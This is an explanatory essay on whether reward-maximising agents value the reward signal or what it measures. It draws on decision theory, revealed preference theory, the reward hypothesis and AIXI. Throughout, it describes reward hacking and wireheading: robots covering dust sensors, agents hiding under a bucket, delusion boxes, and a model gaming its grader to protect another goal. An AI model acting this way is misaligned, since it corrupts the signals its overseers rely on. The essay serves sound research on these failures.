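# Does a rational agent that maximises reward care about reward?

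## Reward, utility and the question of what an agent cares about

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system, called an agent, learns from a number, called its reward signal, that it receives after it acts. The designers make the reward high for good results and low for poor ones. They do not tell the agent which action is right, so it learns by trial and error which actions bring a high reward. Researchers have used the method on board games, robots and, in recent years, the language models behind chatbots.

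An agent that repeatedly picks the better-rewarded option may want reward. It might instead want whatever the designers meant the reward to measure, or it might want nothing and merely have habits that happen to produce reward. Decision theorists, philosophers of mind and machine-learning researchers have all worked on the question, which is difficult partly because they use "reward", "utility" and "preference" differently.

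### Reward signals and policies

A policy is the rule that takes an agent from what it has observed to what it does next. Engineers can write a policy by hand ("if the floor ahead is dirty, drive forward and brush") or let a learning algorithm find one. Rewards arrive step by step, and the quantity of interest is usually their sum over a run of T steps:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

A good policy will therefore sometimes accept a low reward now to get larger ones later. Many designers also discount future rewards. With a discount rate of 0.9, each step of delay cuts a reward's weight by a tenth, so a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.35.

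The reward signal is meant to track some state of the world, called the thing measured. For a cleaning robot, this is the clean floor its owner wants. The learning algorithm needs a number, so the designers compute one from a camera, a dust sensor or a person's button presses. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of how learning systems might go wrong, points out that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, has to come from some physical device. Some hardware or software always sits between the thing measured and the signal, and an agent with enough freedom of movement could in principle tamper with it.

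### Utility and full rationality

Decision theory starts from preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory*, an agent prefers one option to another when it considers the first more desirable or more worth choosing. Two conditions make a set of preferences orderly. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two options against each other, with ties allowed. Transitivity requires that if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it also ranks C at least as high as A. An agent that violates transitivity by preferring B to A, C to B and A to C will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, leaving it with the option it started with and less money.

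If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options meet both conditions, a utility function can assign each option a number so that the preferred option always has the higher one. These numbers represent only the order of the options. Theorists use gambles to give meaning to the distances between them. Suppose a filthy floor has utility 0, a spotless floor has utility 1, and an agent is indifferent between a half-clean floor for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of a spotless floor and a 1/4 chance of a filthy one. The half-clean floor then has utility 3/4, because 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. This sum of each outcome's utility times its probability is the gamble's expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and two further conditions, some utility function represents the agent as maximising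 expected utility.

A fully rational agent, in this sense, has coherent preferences and chooses the option with the highest expected utility given its beliefs. This standard doesn't limit what the agent values. In her handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Lara Buchak connects this to David Hume, who held that a person can be irrational in choosing poor means to an end but not in having the end itself. A robot can be fully rational whether it values clean floors, high numbers or filth. Reward is a number that the agent or its trainer receives, while utility is a number that summarises how the agent ranks outcomes. The two coincide only if the agent ranks outcomes by their reward, which rationality alone does not require.

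### The robot and the dust sensor

Suppose engineers fit a cleaning robot with a dust sensor. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the sensor detects no dust, and 0 otherwise. It can clean, which leaves the floor clean and earns 1, or idle, which leaves the floor dirty and earns 0. Now suppose two fully rational robots have this design, but one values the reward signal and the other values a clean floor and is indifferent to the signal as such.

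Both robots assign cleaning a utility of 1 and idling a utility of 0, so they agree on that choice and on every gamble between the two. If offered one brush that works nine times in ten and another that works six times in ten, both calculate expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and take the better brush. We cannot tell the robots apart by such choices, however many we record. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in current language models, where the reward comes from a grader, the person, program or model that scores the output. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended goal.

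Now add a third option. The robot can cover the sensor, which leaves the floor dirty and earns 1.

| Option | Floor | Reward signal | Utility if the robot values the signal | Utility if the robot values the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Idle | dirty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the sensor | dirty | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robots now disagree. The signal-valuing robot is indifferent between cleaning the floor and covering the sensor, since each yields a reward of 1, while the floor-valuing robot strictly prefers to clean. Between covering the sensor and idling, the signal-valuing robot strictly prefers to cover, and the floor-valuing robot is indifferent. The signal-valuing robot will prefer covering to cleaning if cleaning has even a small drawback, such as using battery charge, or if dust settles again over time. For example, if a hard-working robot still finds the floor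 dirty at two steps in ten, it collects a reward of 8 over ten steps, whereas covering the sensor from the start would have yielded 10.

A fourth possibility comes from the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), in which AI safety researcher Alex Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For the dust robot, that means covering the sensor rather than cleaning a floor with the sensor unplugged. The floor-valuing robot would make the opposite choice.

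Several papers give similar examples. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes and closes its eyes. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) imagines a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) implements the idea in a small computer environment. An agent waters tomato plants by walking over them and earns reward for each plant that looks watered, but one cell of the grid holds a bucket, and an agent with the bucket on its head sees every plant as watered. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at each step, so an agent that waters the plants usually earns less than the full reward, while an agent wearing the bucket always earns all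 of it. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that are actually watered.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) assigns each state of the world an inner reward ř, which is its true utility. The agent receives only r = d(ř), where the function d depends on the state. In the robot's case, d returns ř unchanged until the robot covers its dust sensor, and then returns 1 whatever the value of ř.

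In wireheading, an agent raises its reward signal by interfering with how a device produces or receives it, without bringing about the thing being measured. In specification gaming, the agent leaves the device alone and scores well through a solution that the designers did not intend. For example, a robot rewarded per gram of dust collected might empty its bag onto the carpet and start again. A robot that valued collecting dust would do the same, so this behaviour does not reveal whether the robot cares about collecting dust or about the reward. Covering the sensor is more informative, because doing so neither collects dust nor cleans anything.

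### Three readings of "caring about reward"

The statement that one can treat an agent as caring about reward may mean any of three things.

Saying that an agent cares about reward may mean that this assumption predicts its choices over some range of situations. In a building where the robot finds nothing to cover the sensor with, assuming that it wants reward and assuming that it wants clean floors both predict every choice correctly. Much of what engineers say about agents is sound in this predictive sense and doesn't need a stronger one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a model that can earn reward both for correct answers and for putting an answer in a box. When the problems are too hard for the model, its format score climbs to the maximum while its accuracy stays near zero, and the guide describes it as chasing whatever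 reward is reachable. An engineer can use that description to predict the failure without any opinion about what the model values.

On the mathematical reading, the statement means that a utility function that follows the reward correctly describes the agent's preferences. Other utility functions may describe them correctly too. When the only options are cleaning and idling, the two utility columns in the table contain the same numbers, so each describes both robots' preferences perfectly. Some theorists think that utility is only a convenient way to write down preferences and refers to nothing real in the agent, a view Buchak calls formalism.

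On the literal reading, reward is what the agent values. This reading fits better with what Buchak calls psychological realism, the view that utility corresponds to something in the agent, such as strength of desire. Buchak observes that if an agent's desires exist independently of its preferences, it can maximise the expectation of some utility function without maximising the expectation of its own utility function. The encyclopedia entry leaves open the related puzzle that there are many ways to have consistent preferences, and surely not all of them amount to pursuing one's true ends.

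Even the literal reading is ambiguous, because an agent can value something terminally, for its own sake, or instrumentally, as a means to something else. Imagine a robot that values clean floors and knows that its owner scraps any machine with a poor score. On a day when it would score poorly, it may cover the sensor so that it can keep cleaning for the rest of the year. In that choice, it behaves just like the signal-valuing robot. Højmark and colleagues deliberately include both cases in their definition for language models. They count a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards, whether it values approval as an end or as a means of protecting another objective.

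Six positions on the question recur in the literature, and they do not all concern the same reading.

- The view that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice, which economists know as revealed preference, concerns the mathematical reading and treats the literal one as adding nothing to it.
- The view that an ideal reward maximiser values the signal itself is a literal claim about an agent whose definition makes expected reward its objective.
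- Those who hold that a rational agent can value what the signal measures also take the statement literally, and deny that rationality forces the agent to value the signal.
- The view that reward shapes an agent without becoming its aim is about the literal reading as it applies to trained systems, for which its defenders generally reject it.
- If caring is an inner state with a certain role, the literal reading is true only of an agent that contains a state which does the work of caring about reward.
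- The view that a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour begins with the predictive reading and holds that sufficiently good prediction is all that the literal one could amount to.

### Designed maximisers and trained policies

Some of these disagreements come from people who have different agents in mind. One kind of agent maximises expected reward by design. Everitt and colleagues define two agents that match the two utility columns of the table. Each has beliefs b about which environment μ it is in, and each selects a policy π by a sum over the possible environments:

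- the signal-valuing agent selects the π that maximises Σ b(μ) · Ĝ(μ, π), where Ĝ is the expected total of observed reward;
- the other selects the π that maximises Σ b(μ) · Ġ(μ, π), where Ġ is the expected total of true reward.

Each agent's objective is part of its definition, so nobody has to infer it from the agent's behaviour. If the agent that maximises Ĝ comes to believe that covering the sensor yields more reward than cleaning, it covers the sensor.

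During training, a policy acts, a sensor or grader returns a number, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's internal parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more likely in similar situations. In the standard arrangement, the algorithm receives the reward and the policy does not use it to choose actions, so engineers can disconnect the sensor after training and the policy will still run. A cleaning robot's policy, for example, might detect and pursue clean floors, predict the sensor's reading, or only follow a routine (drive forward, brush, turn at the wall) that represents neither. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can consistently take highly rewarded actions without any internal representation of reward.

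*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives three forecasts of what will drive more powerful AI systems: they will pursue reward intrinsically, they will have a mixture of context-dependent patterns that reward has reinforced, or they may end up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each forecast is justified in the same way, because a system with any of these motivations would behave in ways that score well in training. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the difference matters in practice because systems that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated the behaviour.

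Putting the bucket within reach during training also does not settle whether an agent cares about reward. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on their environments for a million steps per run. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score in the environments where the two differ, including the tomato garden. A policy that spends its time under the bucket might be predicting reward and going where the prediction is highest. It might equally have acquired a strong tendency to walk to that cell and stay there, because training reinforced that behaviour.

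## The view that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice

An agent that stays under the bucket because it predicts reward there behaves just like one that stays there from habit. The difference does not matter to an economist who holds that preferences are only patterns of choice. On this view, preferring something just means reliably choosing it, so an agent that reliably chooses the better-rewarded option prefers reward. This is the most direct argument that a reward-maximising agent cares about reward, and the view behind it has been influential in economics for decades.

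### Revealed preference theory

In 1938, Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility from economics. Economists explained consumers' purchases by their preferences, which they represented with a utility function. Most economists thought that nobody could measure utility. Samuelson did not want the theory to rest on something unobservable, so he tried to derive its results from conditions on choices alone. Under his main condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, an agent that picks A when B is on offer must not pick B on another occasion when A is on offer.

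People break this rule for ordinary reasons. Dietrich and List give the example of a polite guest who always takes the second-largest piece of cake to avoid taking the largest. From a large, a medium and a small piece, the guest takes the medium one. If the large piece is gone, the guest takes the small one, and so has picked medium over small and then small over medium.

*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts that Samuelson's condition did not yield everything that utility theory implied about consumer demand, and that Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap in 1950 with a stronger condition. Houthakker's condition also forbids cycles that run through several choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Assuming that consumers' choices meet it has the same implications for what they would buy as assuming that they maximise utility. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed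 how to construct a utility function from a finite set of recorded choices, although the programme had begun as an attempt to eliminate utility.

An engineer who has logged a thousand of a cleaning robot's choices between rooms and brushes could fit a utility function to them and use it to predict choices between new combinations. But the log may not reveal what the robot prefers. In *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2014) point out that theorists usually assume an observer sees every option an agent would choose from a set, whereas Afriat's approach assumes the observer sees only one of them. If the engineer sees the robot clean when it could have covered its dust sensor, the robot may prefer cleaning, or it may be indifferent and have picked arbitrarily. The observation therefore does not rule out that the robot values only the signal.

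Beck distinguishes the research programme from two philosophical claims that economists have attached to it. The first is that economists should rely only on data about choices and leave aside psychology, neuroscience and what people say about themselves. The second is that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice, so saying that an agent prefers A to B means only that the agent chooses A in certain circumstances in which B is available. One can use Afriat's methods and reject both claims, as Beck does.

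Only the claim about what preferences are would settle whether the robot prefers reward. Beck calls this claim a narrow behaviourism because it covers only the word "preference" as economists use it in their models. An economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her state of mind. Mentalists reject the claim and hold that preferences are real states that underlie choices. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List compare such states to electrons, which physicists also cannot observe directly.

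Thoma (2021) makes a good modern case for the behavioural reading in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long deliberation, and psychologists disagree about how these processes work. If preferences are patterns of choice, an economist can apply the theory without settling how they work. Researchers have applied it fruitfully to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. Thoma requires only that an agent respond consistently to what it believes or registers about its surroundings.

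A cleaning robot can meet that requirement. Engineers often do not know whether a trained policy predicts its reward or follows a routine, but on Thoma's reading they can ascribe preferences to it without knowing. If the robot consistently chooses the higher reward, it prefers the higher reward, and someone who asks whether it *really* prefers reward has misunderstood the word "prefer".

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

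The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem goes beyond rankings by using choices between gambles. Besides completeness and transitivity, it has two axioms about chance:

- Independence: if an agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability, and C otherwise, to a gamble that gives B with the same probability, and C otherwise. A robot that would rather clean than idle should therefore prefer "heads clean, tails recharge" to "heads idle, tails recharge", however the coin is weighted.
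- Continuity: if an agent ranks A above B and B above C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always ranks gambles by their expected utility. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, adding the same number to all of them, or doing both gives another function that represents the agent's preferences equally well, and no other change does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They differ in their zero and in the size of a degree, but whichever of two temperature differences is larger in Celsius is also larger in Fahrenheit.

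Suppose that engineers give the dust-sensor robot a random switch that starts one of its programs. The robot likes cleaning best and idling least, so they set u(clean) = 1 and u(idle) = 0. They then look for the gamble between cleaning and idling that the robot finds exactly as good as covering the sensor. If the break-even chance of cleaning is 0.3, then

u(cover) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

The break-even point would be 1 for a robot that valued only the signal and 0 for one that valued only the floor, so 0.3 fits a robot that gives some weight to both. The engineers could equally write the utilities of cleaning, idling and covering the sensor as 20, 10 and 13. Covering the sensor would still lie three tenths of the way from idling to cleaning, and the uniqueness clause guarantees that this proportion is the same in every utility function that represents the robot's preferences.

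A behaviourist can reasonably say that these numbers capture everything worth knowing about how much the robot prefers a high signal over a dirty floor. But the engineers obtained them by offering the third option. When the robot can only clean or idle, the uniqueness clause doesn't help distinguish a robot that values the signal from one that values the floor, because the same numbers describe both. The theorem fixes the numbers for a given list of options, and whoever applies it has to supply that list.

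### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed a related thesis in reinforcement learning, called the reward hypothesis. It holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives, its reward. If the hypothesis is true, we can describe any agent that has a goal as a reward maximiser, which seems to imply that every such agent cares about reward.

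*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. It represents a goal as a preference ordering over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. If the ordering satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be defined as the utility of the history that includes the step minus the utility of the history before it. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the utility gained. However, the reward for one step may depend on everything that came before, so the agent or an observer may need to remember the whole history to compute it.

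Engineers normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's most recent experience. For this, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, and let A and B be two histories that could follow it. The axiom amounts to the requirement that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on t. An opening step may make later events matter less, as discounting does, but it must never reverse which continuation is better. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward function r, together with the discount γ, represents them through the rule

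u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every history h. The reward function is unique except that one can multiply it by any positive number.

Some simple goals fail the test. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues describe an environment with two states and two actions, in which the designer wants the agent to take a different action in each state. This is like an owner who wants a robot to vacuum one room and mop the other, and doesn't mind which is which. Vacuuming and mopping earn rewards V₁ and M₁ in the kitchen, and V₂ and M₂ in the hall. The acceptable plans earn V₁ + M₂ and M₁ + V₂, and the unacceptable ones earn V₁ + V₂ and M₁ + M₂. Both pairs add up to V₁ + M₁ + V₂ + M₂, so whatever numbers the owner picks, the two acceptable plans cannot both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. The fifth axiom fails here because the better task for the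 hall depends on which task the robot did in the kitchen.

Another of their examples is a robot that should always move in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) briefly explains why no Markov reward expresses this task. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, any policy that mixes the two is also optimal.

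Such cases are common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly all the settings some of the tasks had no suitable Markov reward function. These functions fail because they can't take account of earlier events that the current state doesn't record. If the robot's observations in the hall include a record of what it did in the kitchen, the owner can reward the right combination.

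Extra memory does not help with goals that break the other axioms. Bowling and colleagues discuss agents that must maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Suppose a robot should clean as much as possible without letting its expected quietness score fall below 0. Cleaning scores 1 for cleanliness and −1 for quietness, and resting scores 0 for cleanliness and 1 for quietness.

- Cleaning for certain has an expected quietness of −1, which is too low. Cleaning or resting on the toss of a coin has an expected quietness of 0, which is allowed, so the robot should prefer the coin toss.
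- Now mix each of these plans half and half with resting. The first plan becomes a one-half chance of cleaning, which is allowed, and the second becomes a one-quarter chance. The robot should now prefer the first.

Mixing both plans with the same alternative has reversed the preference, which independence forbids. Completeness also rules out goals that involve values that can't be compared. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) note in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that writing a goal as a reward function requires assuming that its values are comparable, while some philosophers think that happiness and justice are not.

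Even where all five axioms hold, the result supports the behaviourist less than it seems to. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences and construct a reward function that represents them, but their proof does not require that the agent receive that function's values as a signal. For example, suppose a robot values a clean floor and can observe whether its sensor is covered. Its preferences may be perfectly represented by a function that equals 1 when the sensor detects no dust and is uncovered, and 0 otherwise. The signal it receives, however, equals 1 whenever the sensor detects no dust. The two differ when the sensor is covered, and in that case the robot acts on the function that represents its preferences. It therefore maximises a reward function while being indifferent to the reward signal it receives.

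Bowling and colleagues note that "received" in Sutton's hypothesis can mean two things. The reward may be a number that the agent can find in, or compute from, its own observations, in which case the preferences are the agent's, or a number that someone outside supplies, in which case they are the designer's. The dust sensor fits the second reading, because the engineers chose what it would reward. At best, its signal encodes what the engineers want. Whether the robot wants the same thing, or wants the signal, is a separate question.

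### Preferences and beliefs

A behaviourist can accept all this and still point to the agent's choices about the actual signal. On this view, if the robot reliably picks the option with the higher sensor reading, it prefers higher readings. Most philosophers of economics reject this step, and one of their two main reasons is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows the agent's beliefs.

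Beck illustrates the argument with an example from Thoma. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam prefers eating wasabi will make poor predictions about Sam's next meal. If preferences were just choices, knowing what someone chose would be enough to know what they preferred.

The robot can be in Sam's position. Suppose it covers its sensor, and an engineer concludes that it prefers a high signal to a clean floor. The robot may instead value a clean floor and falsely believe that covering the sensor is a quick way to get one, because it takes the lack of dust readings as proof that the floor would be clean. A robot that values the signal would cover its sensor just as readily.

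Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists have to take beliefs into account, but only when describing the options. According to Beck, she thinks a good description should agree with what the agent believes about the available actions, provided those beliefs are consistent, and should include any feature the agent perceives whose presence or absence would change a choice. Sam's option then becomes "eat a spoonful of avocado cream", and Sam's choice reveals a preference for avocado. The preference is still only a pattern of choice, although the descriptions of the options now include some information about Sam's mind. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism and considers it harmless, since the economist makes no assumption about what motivates Sam.

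Beck doubts that Thoma's account keeps motives out of the description. Sam believes many things about the spoonful, such as that it is green and on the left of the table, and most of them do not belong there. Thoma includes only those that would change his choice. But the obvious explanation of why a feature changes someone's choice is that their preferences are sensitive to it, so Thoma's condition selects the same features as rival proposals that explicitly mention preferences. Thoma might answer that an experimenter can find these features by varying them one at a time and watching what Sam does, without any theory of why they matter. That seems right about the method, but it doesn't refute Beck's narrower conclusion that someone who already accepts preferences as states behind choices has no reason to give them up because of this procedure.

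Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends the view that preferences are an agent's rankings of alternatives, based on everything the agent finds relevant. He tests Thoma's proposal on an example borrowed from Francesco Guala. Vincent goes to Pizza Bella Napoli because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better but also goes to Bella Napoli, because he wrongly believes that Vesuvio is closed. Thoma would say that Vesuvio was not among Tony's options. Hausman objects that the two men would then have made different choices even though they walked into the same restaurant, and that nobody can observe what they chose between. To find out what Tony's options were, an economist has to work out what he believes, and inferring his beliefs from his behaviour requires assumptions about what he prefers.

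Hausman acknowledges that Thoma could reply that economists do not need a theory of how to attribute beliefs. A market researcher may be able to assume that shoppers know what is on the shelf, but someone studying the robot cannot assume that it knows whether the floor is clean, because part of what they are trying to find out is whether it believes the floor is clean when its sensor is covered.

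Hausman also objects to the use of hypothetical choices. Thoma defines preference as what an agent does *or would* choose, and she needs hypothetical choices because a robot that has never come across a cover has made no choice about covering its sensor. Hausman replies that a hypothetical choice is a prediction. To predict that someone would choose toast over bran flakes, a theorist must attribute to them a present disposition to choose toast if they believed both were available, and he regards such a disposition as a preference in the mentalist's sense. Guala holds that preferences are belief-dependent dispositions that different kinds of mechanism can produce, and Hausman agrees that we may ascribe such dispositions to committees, animals and robots. The robot's preference would then be a feature of how it is built that also explains choices it has not yet made.

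Agents can also have preferences about things they never get to choose. The book chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* mentions someone who prefers that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. Hausman makes the same point about voters, who choose how to vote but not who wins. Their votes are hard to explain without their preferences about the winner.

### Preferences and causes

The other main objection is that, on this view, preferences cannot explain choices. Economists often say that people choose something because they prefer it. Beck observes that if the preference is the choice, then "I chose the vegetarian dish because I preferred it" means only that I chose it because I chose it. Saying "The robot covers its sensor because it prefers reward" would also explain nothing.

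Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the objection depends on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject in favour of a unificationist one. On a unificationist view, a theory explains facts by bringing many of them under a few general patterns. Saying that the robot prefers reward could explain today's choice by placing it in a pattern that covers thousands of others. That pattern may be all an engineer needs to predict the robot in familiar surroundings.

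Other defenders keep causal explanation and try to show that choices can cause choices. They use the interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if some possible manipulation of X alone would change Y. Beck tests this defence on the independence axiom. Someone who prefers coffee to tea should also prefer a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea, so a behaviourist has to say that choosing coffee causes the choice of the coffee gamble. If somebody intervenes on the first choice alone, for example by pushing the person's hand towards the tea, whatever produces the person's choices stays the same, and the person will still pick the coffee gamble. An intervention that changed both choices would have to change whatever produces them. Similarly, an engineer who overrides the robot's motors so that it idles for a minute has not changed what it will do in the next room.

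Thoma argues separately that the causes of choice do not belong in decision theory. People ordinarily explain their actions by coarse desires, such as a desire for coffee. The preferences in decision theory have to be much more specific, since someone who usually drinks coffee may take tea before an important meeting to stay calm. To keep these choices consistent, a theorist has to distinguish coffee on a quiet day from coffee before a meeting, and so on for every circumstance that might matter. Thoma doubts that people have attitudes to such detailed options, and concludes that these preferences are better understood as summaries of behaviour.

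Beck replies that the mechanism that makes the agent choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings could itself be the preference, even if the agent is never aware of all of it. Suppose an observer sees the agent only on quiet days and fits a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. The function summarises the record perfectly but is wrong about what produces the choices, as will become clear when the agent chooses tea before the first important meeting. The function that gives reward the higher utility has the same problem when engineers have watched the robot only in buildings where it finds nothing to cover the sensor with.

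Thoma thinks that people have coarse desires, and that a pattern of choices can help us infer them. On her account, a robot can prefer reward in the decision theorist's sense without that settling whether it wants reward, or wants anything at all. Anyone who takes "cares about" to mean "chooses" has to go further than she does, and further than the narrow behaviourism that Beck criticises.

### Signal or floor

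What revealed preference theory implies about the robot depends on how we describe its options, which is disputed. Suppose engineers record two robots in three situations, each lasting ten steps. The brackets show the number of steps on which the floor is clean and the total reward signal.

| Options on offer | Robot 1 chooses | Robot 2 chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Clean a dusty house (8 clean, signal 8) or cover the sensor (0 clean, signal 10) | Cover | Clean |
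| Use a new brush (10 clean, signal 10) or a worn brush (8 clean, signal 8) | New brush | New brush |
| Use a worn brush (8 clean, signal 8) or idle (0 clean, signal 0) | Worn brush | Worn brush |

If the engineers describe the options by their signal, Robot 1 always chooses the higher number. Robot 2 chooses 8 over 10 in the dusty house and 10 over 8 when it picks a brush, which breaks the weak axiom. If they describe the options by the state of the floor, Robot 2 always chooses more clean steps, and Robot 1 breaks the axiom by choosing 0 clean steps over 8 and later 8 over 0. One could conclude that the right description is the one that makes a robot's choices consistent, so that Robot 1 prefers reward and Robot 2 prefers clean floors.

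Consistency is too easy to obtain, because we can always describe the options more finely. The polite guest stops breaking the weak axiom once we distinguish "the medium piece when a larger one is there" from "the medium piece when it is the largest". An engineer who insists on describing options by the floor can likewise treat "8 clean steps with a cover within reach" and "8 clean steps with no cover within reach" as different options, which makes Robot 1 consistent again. With enough such distinctions, any behaviour maximises some utility function, a difficulty that a later section discusses. Theorists therefore need a rule about which distinctions to allow. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* adopts the economist Kenneth Arrow's requirement that a description include "everything that matters to the agent". To apply this requirement to the robot, the engineers would already need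 to know whether the signal or the floor matters to the robot.

Thoma's conditions are more definite, but they make the answer depend on the robot's beliefs. If Robot 1 believes that covering the sensor leaves the floor dirty, the engineers should describe covering it as 0 clean steps and a signal of 10, and the robot's choice is good evidence that it prefers the signal. If Robot 1 believes that a covered sensor means a clean floor, they should describe the same act as 10 clean steps. It has then chosen 10 clean steps over 8, 10 over 8 again, and 8 over 0, and a robot that preferred clean floors would make the same choices.

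A strict behaviourist could say that Robot 1 prefers both high signals and what it takes to be clean floors, since it reliably chooses both. On this view the robot does prefer reward, but by the same reasoning it also prefers clean floors. Finding out which of the two it cares about requires evidence of what the robot registers about the floor once the cover is on, and the three choices in the table do not provide that evidence.

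## The view that an ideal reward maximiser values the signal itself

Theorists who study ideal agents specify an agent's objective and beliefs and then work out what it would do, so they do not have to infer either from its choices. Several have argued that a clever enough agent whose objective is expected reward will act on the reward signal rather than on what the signal measures. The argument holds only if such an agent would find a better way to raise the signal than doing the task.

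### AIXI

The standard ideal agent in this literature is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts without knowing what environment it is in. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives each a weight, and follows the policy with the highest weighted average of expected reward.

The value of a policy π in an environment ν is the expected sum of its discounted rewards:

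V(π, ν) = E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, and γ₁ is the importance that the agent gives to that step. AIXI follows the policy that maximises

Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over all computable environments. K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν. Simple environments therefore count for more, and one that needs three extra bits gets an eighth of the weight. As observations and rewards come in, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the environments that predicted them well.

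*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Other agents can still earn more in some environments. Nobody can build AIXI, because its weights and values are not computable. Theorists use it to ask what an agent with unlimited hypotheses and computing power would do.

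In both formulas, r₁, r₂ and so on stand for the numbers that AIXI receives, and neither formula has a term for a clean floor. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI models only agents that maximise an external reward signal. A robot under AIXI's control would clean only while it expected cleaning to yield more reward than anything else.

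In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) simulated a simplified relative of AIXI that averages over a small set of environments. The agent lives on a grid and searches for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile alters the agent so that everything it observes from then on carries the maximum reward. The agent plans six steps ahead, and as soon as the altering tile comes within that range, it stops looking for the dispenser and heads for the altering tile. Afterwards it does nothing useful, since every action yields the same reward. Unlike the trained policies that used the bucket in the tomato garden, this agent chooses by calculating expected reward, so habit cannot explain its behaviour.

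### The delusion box

Reinforcement learning theorists usually assume that the device producing the reward lies outside the agent's environment. The agent can then raise its reward only by changing the part of the world that the device observes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) objects that for a general-purpose agent, the computer that stores the reward is part of the environment.

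*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with an imaginary device called a delusion box. Everything the agent observes, including the reward, passes through the box. At each step the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. The box starts by passing everything on unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any observation with another. Covering a dust sensor is a crude way of doing this.

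Ring and Orseau consider four agents that plan in the same way as AIXI but get their utility from different things.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its latest observation | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Makes the box output those observations |
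| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Makes the box output something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Does not use it consistently, because its own program teaches it little about the world |

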